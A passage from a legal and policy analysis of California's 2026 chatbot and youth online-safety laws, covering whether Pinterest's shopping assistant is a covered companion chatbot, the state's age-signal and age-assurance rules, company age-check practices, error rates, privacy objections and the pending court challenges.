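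ZwillGen thought a general-purpose model would likely be covered if a user could prompt it to show human-like qualities over several turns. By that reasoning, restricting the assistant to shopping would help Pinterest only if the restriction were reliable and users could not easily get around it.

The definition also mentions "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The assistant knows a user's taste from her boards and saved images, but Pinterest did not say at the launch whether it also remembers earlier conversations. Eichen and Leong think a covered system must be able to recall a user's past interactions. If saving a picture of a lamp counts as an interaction, the assistant clearly meets this test, but the more natural reading is that the interactions must be with the chatbot. ZwillGen's earlier commentary interpreted the definition more broadly, so that several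 turns in one conversation would be enough, such as a user asking for a rug, then a cheaper one, then a green one.

A chatbot may not need to be able to sustain a relationship for the law to apply. Under the statute, a system can meet social needs "including by" showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship, and "including" usually introduces examples. A chatbot that forgets everything could still qualify if it comforts people well enough in a single conversation. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the features as though a chatbot needed all of them, whereas Bass, Berry & Sims joins them with "or". If a chatbot does need all of them, Pinterest could probably keep the assistant outside the law by giving it no memory of conversations.

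Retail Dive reported that Ask Pinterest retains context across sessions, which makes it more likely to be covered. If it counts as a companion chatbot and teenagers can use it, Pinterest will have to give them the law's full protections from July 2027.

### The exclusions

Pinterest could also argue that the assistant is a bot "used only for customer service", which the law excludes. The assistant can help someone choose a lamp, as staff in a furniture shop do, and most people would call that customer service. But Pinterest's shopping links lead to advertisers' websites, so the assistant is often helping people choose things that other companies sell.

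The same exclusion in SB 243 covers bots used only for "a business' operational purposes" or for "productivity and analysis related to source information". A court would probably limit the first phrase to a company's internal operations, because if it included everything a business offers the public, it would exempt ChatGPT. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised the second as "internal productivity", which suggests that it doesn't cover planning a dinner party, though that might count as productivity in ordinary speech. The exclusion for voice assistants does not help Pinterest either, because it covers only stand-alone devices and the assistant is part of an app.

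Because of the word "only", Pinterest could also lose the exclusion if a few users tell the assistant their troubles. That assumes "used" refers to what people do with a bot. If it refers to what the company deploys the bot for, purpose matters after all, and Pinterest's statement about what it builds becomes useful evidence.

Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* lists virtual shopping assistants among the chatbots that might be covered, specifically those that remember preferences, carry on a dialogue over several sessions and feel anthropomorphic. Pinterest's comparison of its own assistant to "a best friend" would support the view that it feels anthropomorphic.

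### What coverage would cost Pinterest

Coverage would cost Pinterest fairly little while it keeps teenagers out. The table shows its position under the two California chatbot laws.

| Duty or risk | Not a companion chatbot | Companion chatbot, adults only | Companion chatbot open to teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish users' ages | No | Yes, apparently from January 2027 | Yes, unless it protects all users as children |
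| Publish how it does so | No | From July 2027 | From July 2027, in its child safety policy |
| SB 243's suicide protocol and warnings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessments, protected version, audits | No | No | Yes |
| Suit by a child under Adam's Law | No | Probably not | Yes, for harm from a breach of the design duties |

If the assistant is a companion chatbot, SB 243 already requires Pinterest to publish a suicide-prevention protocol for it and to tell users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. A published protocol would suggest that Pinterest's lawyers think the law might apply.

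Pinterest could follow the rules for adults-only services without conceding that they apply. It could easily describe its age check on its website. The check itself would be harder, because a birth date typed in at sign-up would probably not be enough, and a stricter check would put off some adults.

### A 16-year-old who gets past the age check

Suppose the law does cover the assistant, and in September 2027 a 16-year-old gets past the adults-only rule. She says she wants to lose weight quickly, the assistant encourages her to skip meals, and she becomes seriously ill.

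If Pinterest's age check fell short of the required standard, a prosecutor could sue for a breach of section 21811, the section on age in the text that GovBuddy reproduces. But if Pinterest used the required method and got a wrong answer, perhaps because the girl was on her mother's phone, it has probably complied, so the prosecutor would have no case.

The girl's own claim is weaker. Under section 21816, she can sue only over the design duties in section 21812(d), which bind an operator that "permits a child user to access" the chatbot. For those duties, section 21810.5(j) also limits "operator" to one that "allows child users once age has been determined". Pinterest forbids child users, so she probably has no claim under Adam's Law. Her family also can't sue over the failed age check as an unfair business practice, because section 21816 bars private suits under California's Unfair Competition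 Law based on a breach of Adam's Law.

This reading follows the words of the statute, and no court has yet tested it. Eichen and Leong support part of it, but they describe an operator that "identifies and excludes minors", meaning one that succeeds in keeping them out. Published commentary doesn't seem to have dealt with an operator that tries to exclude minors and fails.

The family's best argument would be about the word "permits". Someone who leaves a gate open under a "no entry" sign arguably permits people to walk in. Oddly, the literal reading would also let families sue a company that checked ages properly and let teenagers in, but not one that never established anyone's age, because the second company would not be allowing children in "once age has been determined". A judge may well refuse to reward a company for breaking the rule. The argument is stronger still if the company knew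 the girl's age. If her phone had sent a signal showing that she was 16 or 17, and the assistant had kept responding, it would be hard to deny that Pinterest permitted her to use it.

She would have other legal options in any case. SB 243 would help if she had talked about suicide and Pinterest had no protocol. That protocol doesn't have to cover dieting, so she would need an ordinary claim, such as negligence or product liability, to sue over the advice to skip meals. According to the Assembly committee, a Florida judge rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defence in the Setzer family's case and let the case proceed on a product liability theory before it settled.

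### If Pinterest admitted teenagers

If the assistant is a companion chatbot, opening it to teenagers might not immediately require a risk assessment. Pinterest could argue that the chatbot was neither new nor substantially modified, because removing an age limit changes who uses it, not how it works. A prosecutor would answer that the chatbot is new to teenagers who have never had access to it.

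Some of the design duties would have little effect on a shopping tool. Few people talk about shopping for more than an hour, so a duty that depends on long conversations would rarely apply. The rule on memory would not affect most of the assistant's personalisation, because it restricts the use of earlier conversations and a teenager's boards aren't conversations. The rule on flattery, however, would require the assistant to be careful with compliments.

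Advertising would be the bigger problem. The law exempts product recommendations that a user explicitly requests, so a 16-year-old could ask for a dress and see dresses. But Pinterest also promotes the assistant's "proactive recommendations", and any paid ones would have to follow the advertising rules. Those rules forbid targeting a child "using personal information about the child in a conversational chat". The last four words could describe where the information came from or where the advertisement appears. Under the second reading, Pinterest probably couldn't use a teenager's boards to choose an advertisement inside the assistant. Boards hold much of what Pinterest knows about a user's taste, but they are not among the kinds of information the law allows for contextual advertising.

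If Pinterest opened Ask Pinterest to teenagers and kept the assistant for adults, it might have to assess and audit both. The design duties apply to a chatbot that children can use, but the sections on risk assessments and audits cover any companion chatbot from an operator that admits children. The assessment of the assistant's risks to children should be short, since the product would be for adults only.

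### AB 1709 and Pinterest's feeds

Children under 16 aren't supposed to use Pinterest Assistant, but they do use Pinterest's feeds. Another law that Newsom signed on 10 September, AB 1709, may change those feeds much more than Adam's Law. It bans social media companies from offering addictive features to users under 16, including autoplay and algorithmic feeds based on a user's history and profile, according to TechSpot's *California bans addictive social media features for children under 16* (2026). Pinterest says it uses machine learning to recommend ideas in its home feed, search and related feeds.

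It may not help Pinterest to argue that it is a visual search service and not social media. The California Assembly's *AB 1709* (2026), an analysis of the April version, noted that the bill defined covered platforms in almost the same words as an earlier state law on addictive feeds. If the signed version kept that definition, how Pinterest's feed works will matter more than how the company describes itself.

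Pinterest wouldn't have to close the accounts of users under 16. EPIC, a privacy group, praised the final law for prohibiting manipulative features instead of banning minors from platforms. But Pinterest might have to fill a 14-year-old's home feed without using what she has saved. It might also have to turn off autoplay, a choice its November controls leave to parents. The penalties reach $50,000 per affected minor, according to Rijo. That is more than three times the maximum for an intentional violation of Adam's Law.

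## How companies must establish users' ages

A company that bars children from its chatbot avoids most of Adam's Law's requirements, but it must first find out which of its users are children. Under section 21811, as reproduced by GovBuddy, the company starts with the age signal under California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043). If that doesn't give it an age, it must use the standard in the state's 2024 social media law, SB 976. Neither system was running when Newsom signed Adam's Law, though both are due to start on 1 January 2027.

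### The age signal

From January, the maker of a device's operating system must ask whoever sets up the device for the age or birth date of its main user. It must then send any app that requests it a signal giving the user's age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or 18 and over. An app's developer must request the signal when someone downloads and launches the app. After that, the law treats the developer as knowing the user's bracket, even if the developer deliberately ignores the signal. The law's current text, reproduced by CalMatters, includes the amendments in AB 1856, which Newsom signed on the same day as Adam's Law, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1856*.

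The app receives only the user's age bracket, not a name or date of birth. A press release on the California Senate website calls the signal "privacy protective" for this reason. The brackets also fit Adam's Law because one begins at 16, the age at which the law's rules on memory and parental blocking change.

The age signal is weak because nobody has to prove the age they enter. The act doesn't require photo ID, as The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws* noted, and Meta, Google, Snap and OpenAI all supported the act. If the user is under 18, the account holder is supposed to be a parent, but the act doesn't require Apple or Google to check. A 16-year-old who sets up her own phone can probably enter her mother's birth date.

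A phone's age setting is still somewhat harder to cheat than a form inside an app. Parents often set up a young child's first phone before the child has a particular app in mind, and companies may not prompt users to change the age afterwards. The setting should work fairly well for ten-year-olds and much less well for 16-year-olds with their own money. No one has measured the error rate yet because the system hasn't started.

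A company must override the signal if it has "clear and convincing" information that the user's age is different. One example in the act is an age that the main account holder has given for someone on a subaccount. A chatbot company may have much more information, since people tell chatbots about their lives. A user with an adult signal who mentions ninth grade once might be a teacher. But if the user asks for help with ninth-grade homework every evening and complains about her parents' curfew, a prosecutor could reasonably say that the company knew the user was a minor.

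Many users won't have an age signal in January. Operating system makers have until July to provide a way to enter an age on devices set up before 2027. Under the act, setup on a new device must require the account holder to enter an age, but older devices need only allow it, so their owners could ignore the request indefinitely. Developers also have until July to request signals for many apps downloaded before 2027. But Adam's Law appears to require chatbot companies to establish users' ages from 1 January, so for some months they may need the fallback standard for a large share of their users.

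The signal also doesn't cover websites. Legislators considered extending it to browsers and websites in 2026 but dropped the idea, according to *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law* (2026), an article by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Open-source operating systems are exempt too. The table shows what a company would know about the same 15-year-old in different situations.

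| How she reaches the chatbot | What the company can rely on |
|---|---|
| App on a phone set up for her in 2027 | A signal that she is 13 to 15 |
| App on her mother's phone | A signal that she is an adult, unless the company has clear evidence otherwise |
| App on a 2025 phone with no age entered | No signal, so the social media standard applies |
| Website, using the same account as in the app | Probably the signal from the app |
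| Website, with no app and no account | No signal, so the social media standard applies |

### The Attorney General's proposed rules

SB 976 restricts personalised feeds and some notifications for minors. From January, a platform may offer them without a parent's consent only if it knows the user is an adult or has "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor. Adam's Law applies the second test to chatbots. Eichen and Leong expect the Attorney General's rules under SB 976 to set the standard in practice.

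The California Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, proposed those rules on 15 May 2026. In late November, it was still reviewing public comments, according to its web page *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). Another state office then has up to 30 working days to review the rules, and a significant change would require at least 15 more days of public comment. The department may therefore miss its legal deadline of 1 January 2027. If it does, the duty in the statute would still begin, but companies would have to decide for themselves what "reasonably determined" means.

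The draft text, California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act Regulations*, lets companies choose their method. It gives these examples:

- estimating age from a face, a voice, hand gestures or the way someone walks
- predicting age from behaviour and account data
- checking an identity document or an official record
- using a cryptographic proof
- using any method that satisfies an international standard for age assurance, ISO/IEC 27566

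A cryptographic proof lets a user show one fact without revealing the document behind it. For example, a phone with a digital driving licence could confirm to a website that its owner is over 18 without revealing their name, address or birth date. This is the most attractive method on the list, but it only works for people who already have a suitable digital credential.

Companies may not rely on a user's own statement that they are an adult, an age limit in the terms of service, or a payment method that minors can get. The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains that minors can easily lie about their age, and that studies have found millions of children under 13 on services that require users to be 13. The same reasoning also counts against the age signal from a user's phone, which the draft accepts as actual knowledge of the user's age. A company may not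 rely on a false birth date that a 16-year-old types into its website, but its app may treat her as an adult if she typed the same date into her phone a year earlier.

A company may not require an identity document or make one its only method of checking age. Some adults don't have one, and a document reveals other personal information, such as a home address. If a check is inconclusive, the company can't treat the user as an adult. It must let users appeal, consider whatever evidence they submit, and explain its decision in writing.

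The draft also requires a company to consider what it already knows, including data it uses for marketing. This is stricter than the rule for apps, where a signal that the user is an adult stands unless the company has clear and convincing evidence against it. On a website, a check could be unreasonable if the company ignored data that merely suggested the user may be a minor. For example, it might be enough that the company's advertising system had put the user in an audience for school supplies and prom dresses.

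Under the draft, a platform must publish a report on its methods, including how often they misclassify minors as adults. Adam's Law requires an adults-only chatbot company to give only a "high-level description" of how it meets the age requirement, which would be far less informative to parents than error rates. It isn't clear that a company covered only by Adam's Law would have to publish error rates, because the law uses SB 976's test for determining age but doesn't mention the report.

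The social media standard also fits Adam's Law imperfectly, because it only separates adults from minors and doesn't identify which teenagers are under 16.

Eichen and Leong report that Colorado's 2026 chatbot law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, and that largely the same techniques should satisfy both Colorado and California. A company that builds a proper check for California will therefore probably use it elsewhere.

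### What companies do now

Most of the companies began checking ages before Adam's Law, and their methods differ a good deal.

**OpenAI** introduced age prediction to ChatGPT in January 2026. It said the software used signals such as how long an account had existed, when its owner was usually active and what age the owner had given. If the software's estimate is unclear, the user gets the teen version. Adults wrongly given that version can confirm their age through Persona, an identity-checking company, for instance with a selfie. This is close to what the draft rules describe, since it combines a behavioural estimate with a form of appeal. But the estimate depends on data about the user's behaviour, so it is of little use for new accounts or visitors who haven't logged in.

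When Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors, it said it had built its own age model and would combine it with outside tools, including Persona. It seems the draft would allow this method too, though that doesn't mean it works well.

**Meta** relies on the age prediction software it used when it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. Since 2022, Instagram has also asked teenagers for a video selfie or an identity document when they try to change their birth date to an adult's. Meta therefore has more experience with age checks than most chatbot companies, and more data to base them on.

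**Anthropic** said in December 2025 that users of Claude must affirm that they are 18 or over when they create an account. If someone says in a conversation that they are younger, software flags the account for review, and Anthropic closes it if the review confirms that the user is under 18. The company said it was also developing a way to detect subtler signs of age. Unless that system is now in place and works, a 15-year-old who never mentions their age in a conversation could use Claude undetected.

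**Pinterest** has said the least about how it establishes users' ages. It relies on the birth date on the account to determine that a user of Pinterest Assistant is at least 18, and it has not described any check on users who enter an adult birth date when they sign up.

Pinterest's adults-only rule still appears to rely on a declared birth date. Anthropic's relied on users ticking a box to declare that they were adults, and on its software to detect minors later. Neither kind of declaration would meet the draft rules on its own. If the law covers Pinterest Assistant and Claude, both companies will need a better way to establish the ages of users without an age signal.

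Pinterest should find this easier in its app, where it must already request the phone's age signal and can use it to decide who sees the assistant. This is roughly the arrangement Ready has wanted for years. On its website, Pinterest would need another method, or could withhold the assistant from users whose age it can't establish. Pinterest may also have to check ages for its personalised home feed. If SB 976 covers that feed, Pinterest must reasonably determine that users are adults before showing it to them without a parent's consent.

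None of the five companies seems to have announced a new age check since Newsom signed Adam's Law. Meta's changes in October and Pinterest's in November were parental controls, which help only once a company knows that a user is a teenager. The companies may be waiting for the final rules, but nothing suggests that the Attorney General will change the draft to accept self-declaration.

### Accuracy near age 18

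Age estimation is least reliable close to the legal limit. In comments to the California Department of Justice, EFF (2025) cited an ongoing federal review of facial age estimation software, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By EFF's account, the software mistook more than 40% of 17-year-olds for adults, and its estimates for people aged 18 to 21 were generally off by three years or more. EFF also reported that the software consistently failed on Black and Asian people.

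EFF opposes age checks and chose the figures that helped its case. Results also vary by product and by the cutoff a company uses. A 17-year-old's face looks much like an 18-year-old's, but a company can miss fewer minors by accepting a face scan only from people who look at least, say, 25 and asking everyone else for more evidence. Many more adults then have to provide that evidence.

Suppose a chatbot has one million users, of whom 10% are minors, and its software correctly identifies 95% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The software misses 5,000 of the 100,000 minors and wrongly restricts 45,000 of the 900,000 adults. Almost a third of the people it flags are adults.

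The share of flagged users who are adults is higher on a service that few minors use. If only 2% of the million users were minors, the same software would miss 1,000 minors and flag 49,000 adults, and 72% of the people it flagged would be adults. A company like Anthropic might be in this position, since it has always told minors not to use its service. It would have to put about 2.6 adults through a second check for each minor it found, and could be tempted to make the software less sensitive.

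On a service with a teen version, the 45,000 adults get stricter replies and perhaps a two-hour limit until they appeal. On an adults-only service they lose access, so a company that excludes children needs a quick appeals process more than one that admits them.

The draft rules give sample error rates that a company might report. These rates are not limits, but they suggest what the state would consider reasonable. The table applies them to the 100,000 minors in the example, assuming 20,000 at each age from 13 to 17.

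| Age | Sample rate of minors mistaken for adults | Minors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1% | 200 |
| 14 | 2% | 400 |
| 15 | 2% | 400 |
| 16 | 8% | 1,600 |
| 17 | 15% | 3,000 |
| All | 5.6% | 5,600 |

More than four in five of the minors the software misses are 16 or 17. If it did only as well on 17-year-olds as the review cited by EFF found, it would miss at least 8,000 of them, more than the table's total for minors of all ages. Facial estimation may therefore not match the state's examples unless companies use a cautious cutoff or combine it with another method.

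These errors matter less than their total suggests. A company that mistakes a 17-year-old for an adult gives her the adult product a few months early. Mistaking a 13-year-old for an adult is much worse, but current methods seem better at avoiding that. A single accuracy figure hides this difference, so there is good reason to ask companies for error rates by age.

The sample rates also leave out users who refuse the check and users whose result is inconclusive. This is reasonable for measuring how many minors get through, since neither group may be treated as adults. But a company could report excellent figures even if it failed to establish the ages of a quarter of its adult users.

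### Privacy

EFF's main objection is that nobody should have to give or verify their age to use the internet. It believes that every method of verification links a person's offline identity to what they do online, and that any company that collects such data can leak or misuse it. This concern is serious for chatbots because people ask them about illnesses, debts and marriages. An adult who has just uploaded a passport might well hesitate to ask about an embarrassing symptom.

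AB 1043 avoids much of this by asking for an age without requiring proof. EFF expects operating system makers to check identities anyway, to protect themselves from penalties of up to $7,500 per affected child. They have less reason to do so than EFF suggests, because a maker that tries in good faith to comply isn't liable for a wrong age signal, and the act doesn't require it to collect more personal information than the signal needs. Apple could demand identity documents, but it would annoy its customers to reduce a risk that is already small.

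*California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, a guide by the law firm Kelley Drye, describes the act as part of a shift away from separate checks on each site, and mentions a data breach at the chat service Discord as an example of the security risks. A single check on the phone means fewer copies of people's documents. The fallback standard reduces that advantage, because every website without a signal has to run its own check.

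The objections to the SB 976 rules are stronger, since those rules do call for evidence of users' ages. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, warned that the rules would encourage people to hand over identity documents and biometric data. CCIA (2026) also argued that age checks put smaller companies at a disadvantage and rely on imperfect software.

The state has answered most of this in the draft. A company can't insist on an identity document. It may collect only the data it needs for the check, may not use the data for anything else, and must delete it immediately afterwards. If a method is known to work worse for some groups, the company must take reasonable steps to correct that, for instance by fixing an unbalanced set of training images. EPIC (2026), which takes privacy as seriously as EFF does, praised the draft for protecting both privacy and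 speech. Their disagreement suggests that the dispute is more about whether any age check is acceptable than about the details.

However, outsiders can't easily see whether companies follow the deletion rule. The duty to correct for bias is also vague. A company could take reasonable steps and still lock out Black adults more often than white adults, and Black adults would then have to spend more time on appeals.

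The state's cost estimate looks low. The California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) puts the average first-year cost of age assurance at $82,707 for operators with the most users. Even in the example with one million users, that would be less than $2 for each wrongly flagged adult, assuming the company spent none of it on the check itself. The department says smaller operators may face relatively higher costs at first, but expects competition among age-check suppliers to bring prices down.

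Strict privacy rules can also lead to more age checks. SB 976 lets a company use age data to comply with that law or "another applicable law". The draft rules leave out the second part, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *FPF Submits Comments to Inform California Children’s Social Media Protections Rulemaking Process*. Read literally, they could stop Meta from using data from a face scan done for Instagram's feed to decide who may use its chatbot, so Meta might have to scan the same face twice. The department could fix this by restoring the missing words.

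### Free speech and the courts

Nobody seems to have challenged Adam's Law or AB 1043 in court by early December 2026, although EFF considers AB 1043 unconstitutional. The litigation so far concerns SB 976, which matters for chatbots because Adam's Law depends on it whenever there is no age signal.

NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, sued in November 2024. Its *Complaint* (2024) argued that requiring age checks violates the First Amendment because adults have a right to read and speak without first proving their age, and minors have free-speech rights too. It cited rulings that had blocked similar requirements in other states. That argument became harder to make in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic sites to verify ages in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. But that case concerned material that states may keep from minors, whereas most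 content in social media feeds and chatbot replies is lawful for a 15-year-old to read.

The courts have not yet decided whether California's age checks are constitutional. Judge Edward Davila, of the federal court in San Jose, held that he couldn't assess them until the Attorney General issued rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal court partially blocks California law requiring social media age verification*. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, agreed that the challenge to the age checks was premature, but it blocked a separate provision that let parents hide the number of likes in a child's feed, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation*.

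Meta, TikTok and Google then filed their own suits against the restrictions on personalised feeds. The Attorney General's office replied that the law "is about protecting speech" and accused the companies of using addictive features to profit from children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*. On 5 August 2026, Davila (2026) found in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* that the companies had not shown the feed provisions were likely to infringe their First Amendment rights. Later that month he refused to block those provisions during the companies' appeal to the Ninth Circuit, because complying would not cause them irreparable harm (MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026)).

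In November 2026, the same three companies sued over AB 1709, the new law on social media features for users under 16. They argue that it violates the First Amendment and conflicts with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from many claims over what their users post, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*. They are trying to block the law before it takes effect in January (Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*). Winning that case would not remove the requirement in Adam's Law to establish users' ages.

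The legal challenge to the age checks themselves will probably resume once the Attorney General's rules are final, because courts can then no longer call it premature. If the companies won, the effect on Adam's Law would be uncertain. A court might hold that chatbot companies must still meet the borrowed standard, since the Legislature wrote it into a separate statute with a different purpose. Or it might find the fallback invalid for the same reasons, leaving companies with only the age signal.

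Adam's Law has one defence that SB 976 lacks. A chatbot company doesn't have to check anyone's age if it gives every user the protections meant for children, so the state can say that no adult has to show identification to talk to a chatbot. The companies would answer that this option restricts adults too much, because it stops chatbots from telling them things that the state only wants to keep from children. This objection is strongest for general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose makers would probably rather check ages than restrict every adult.
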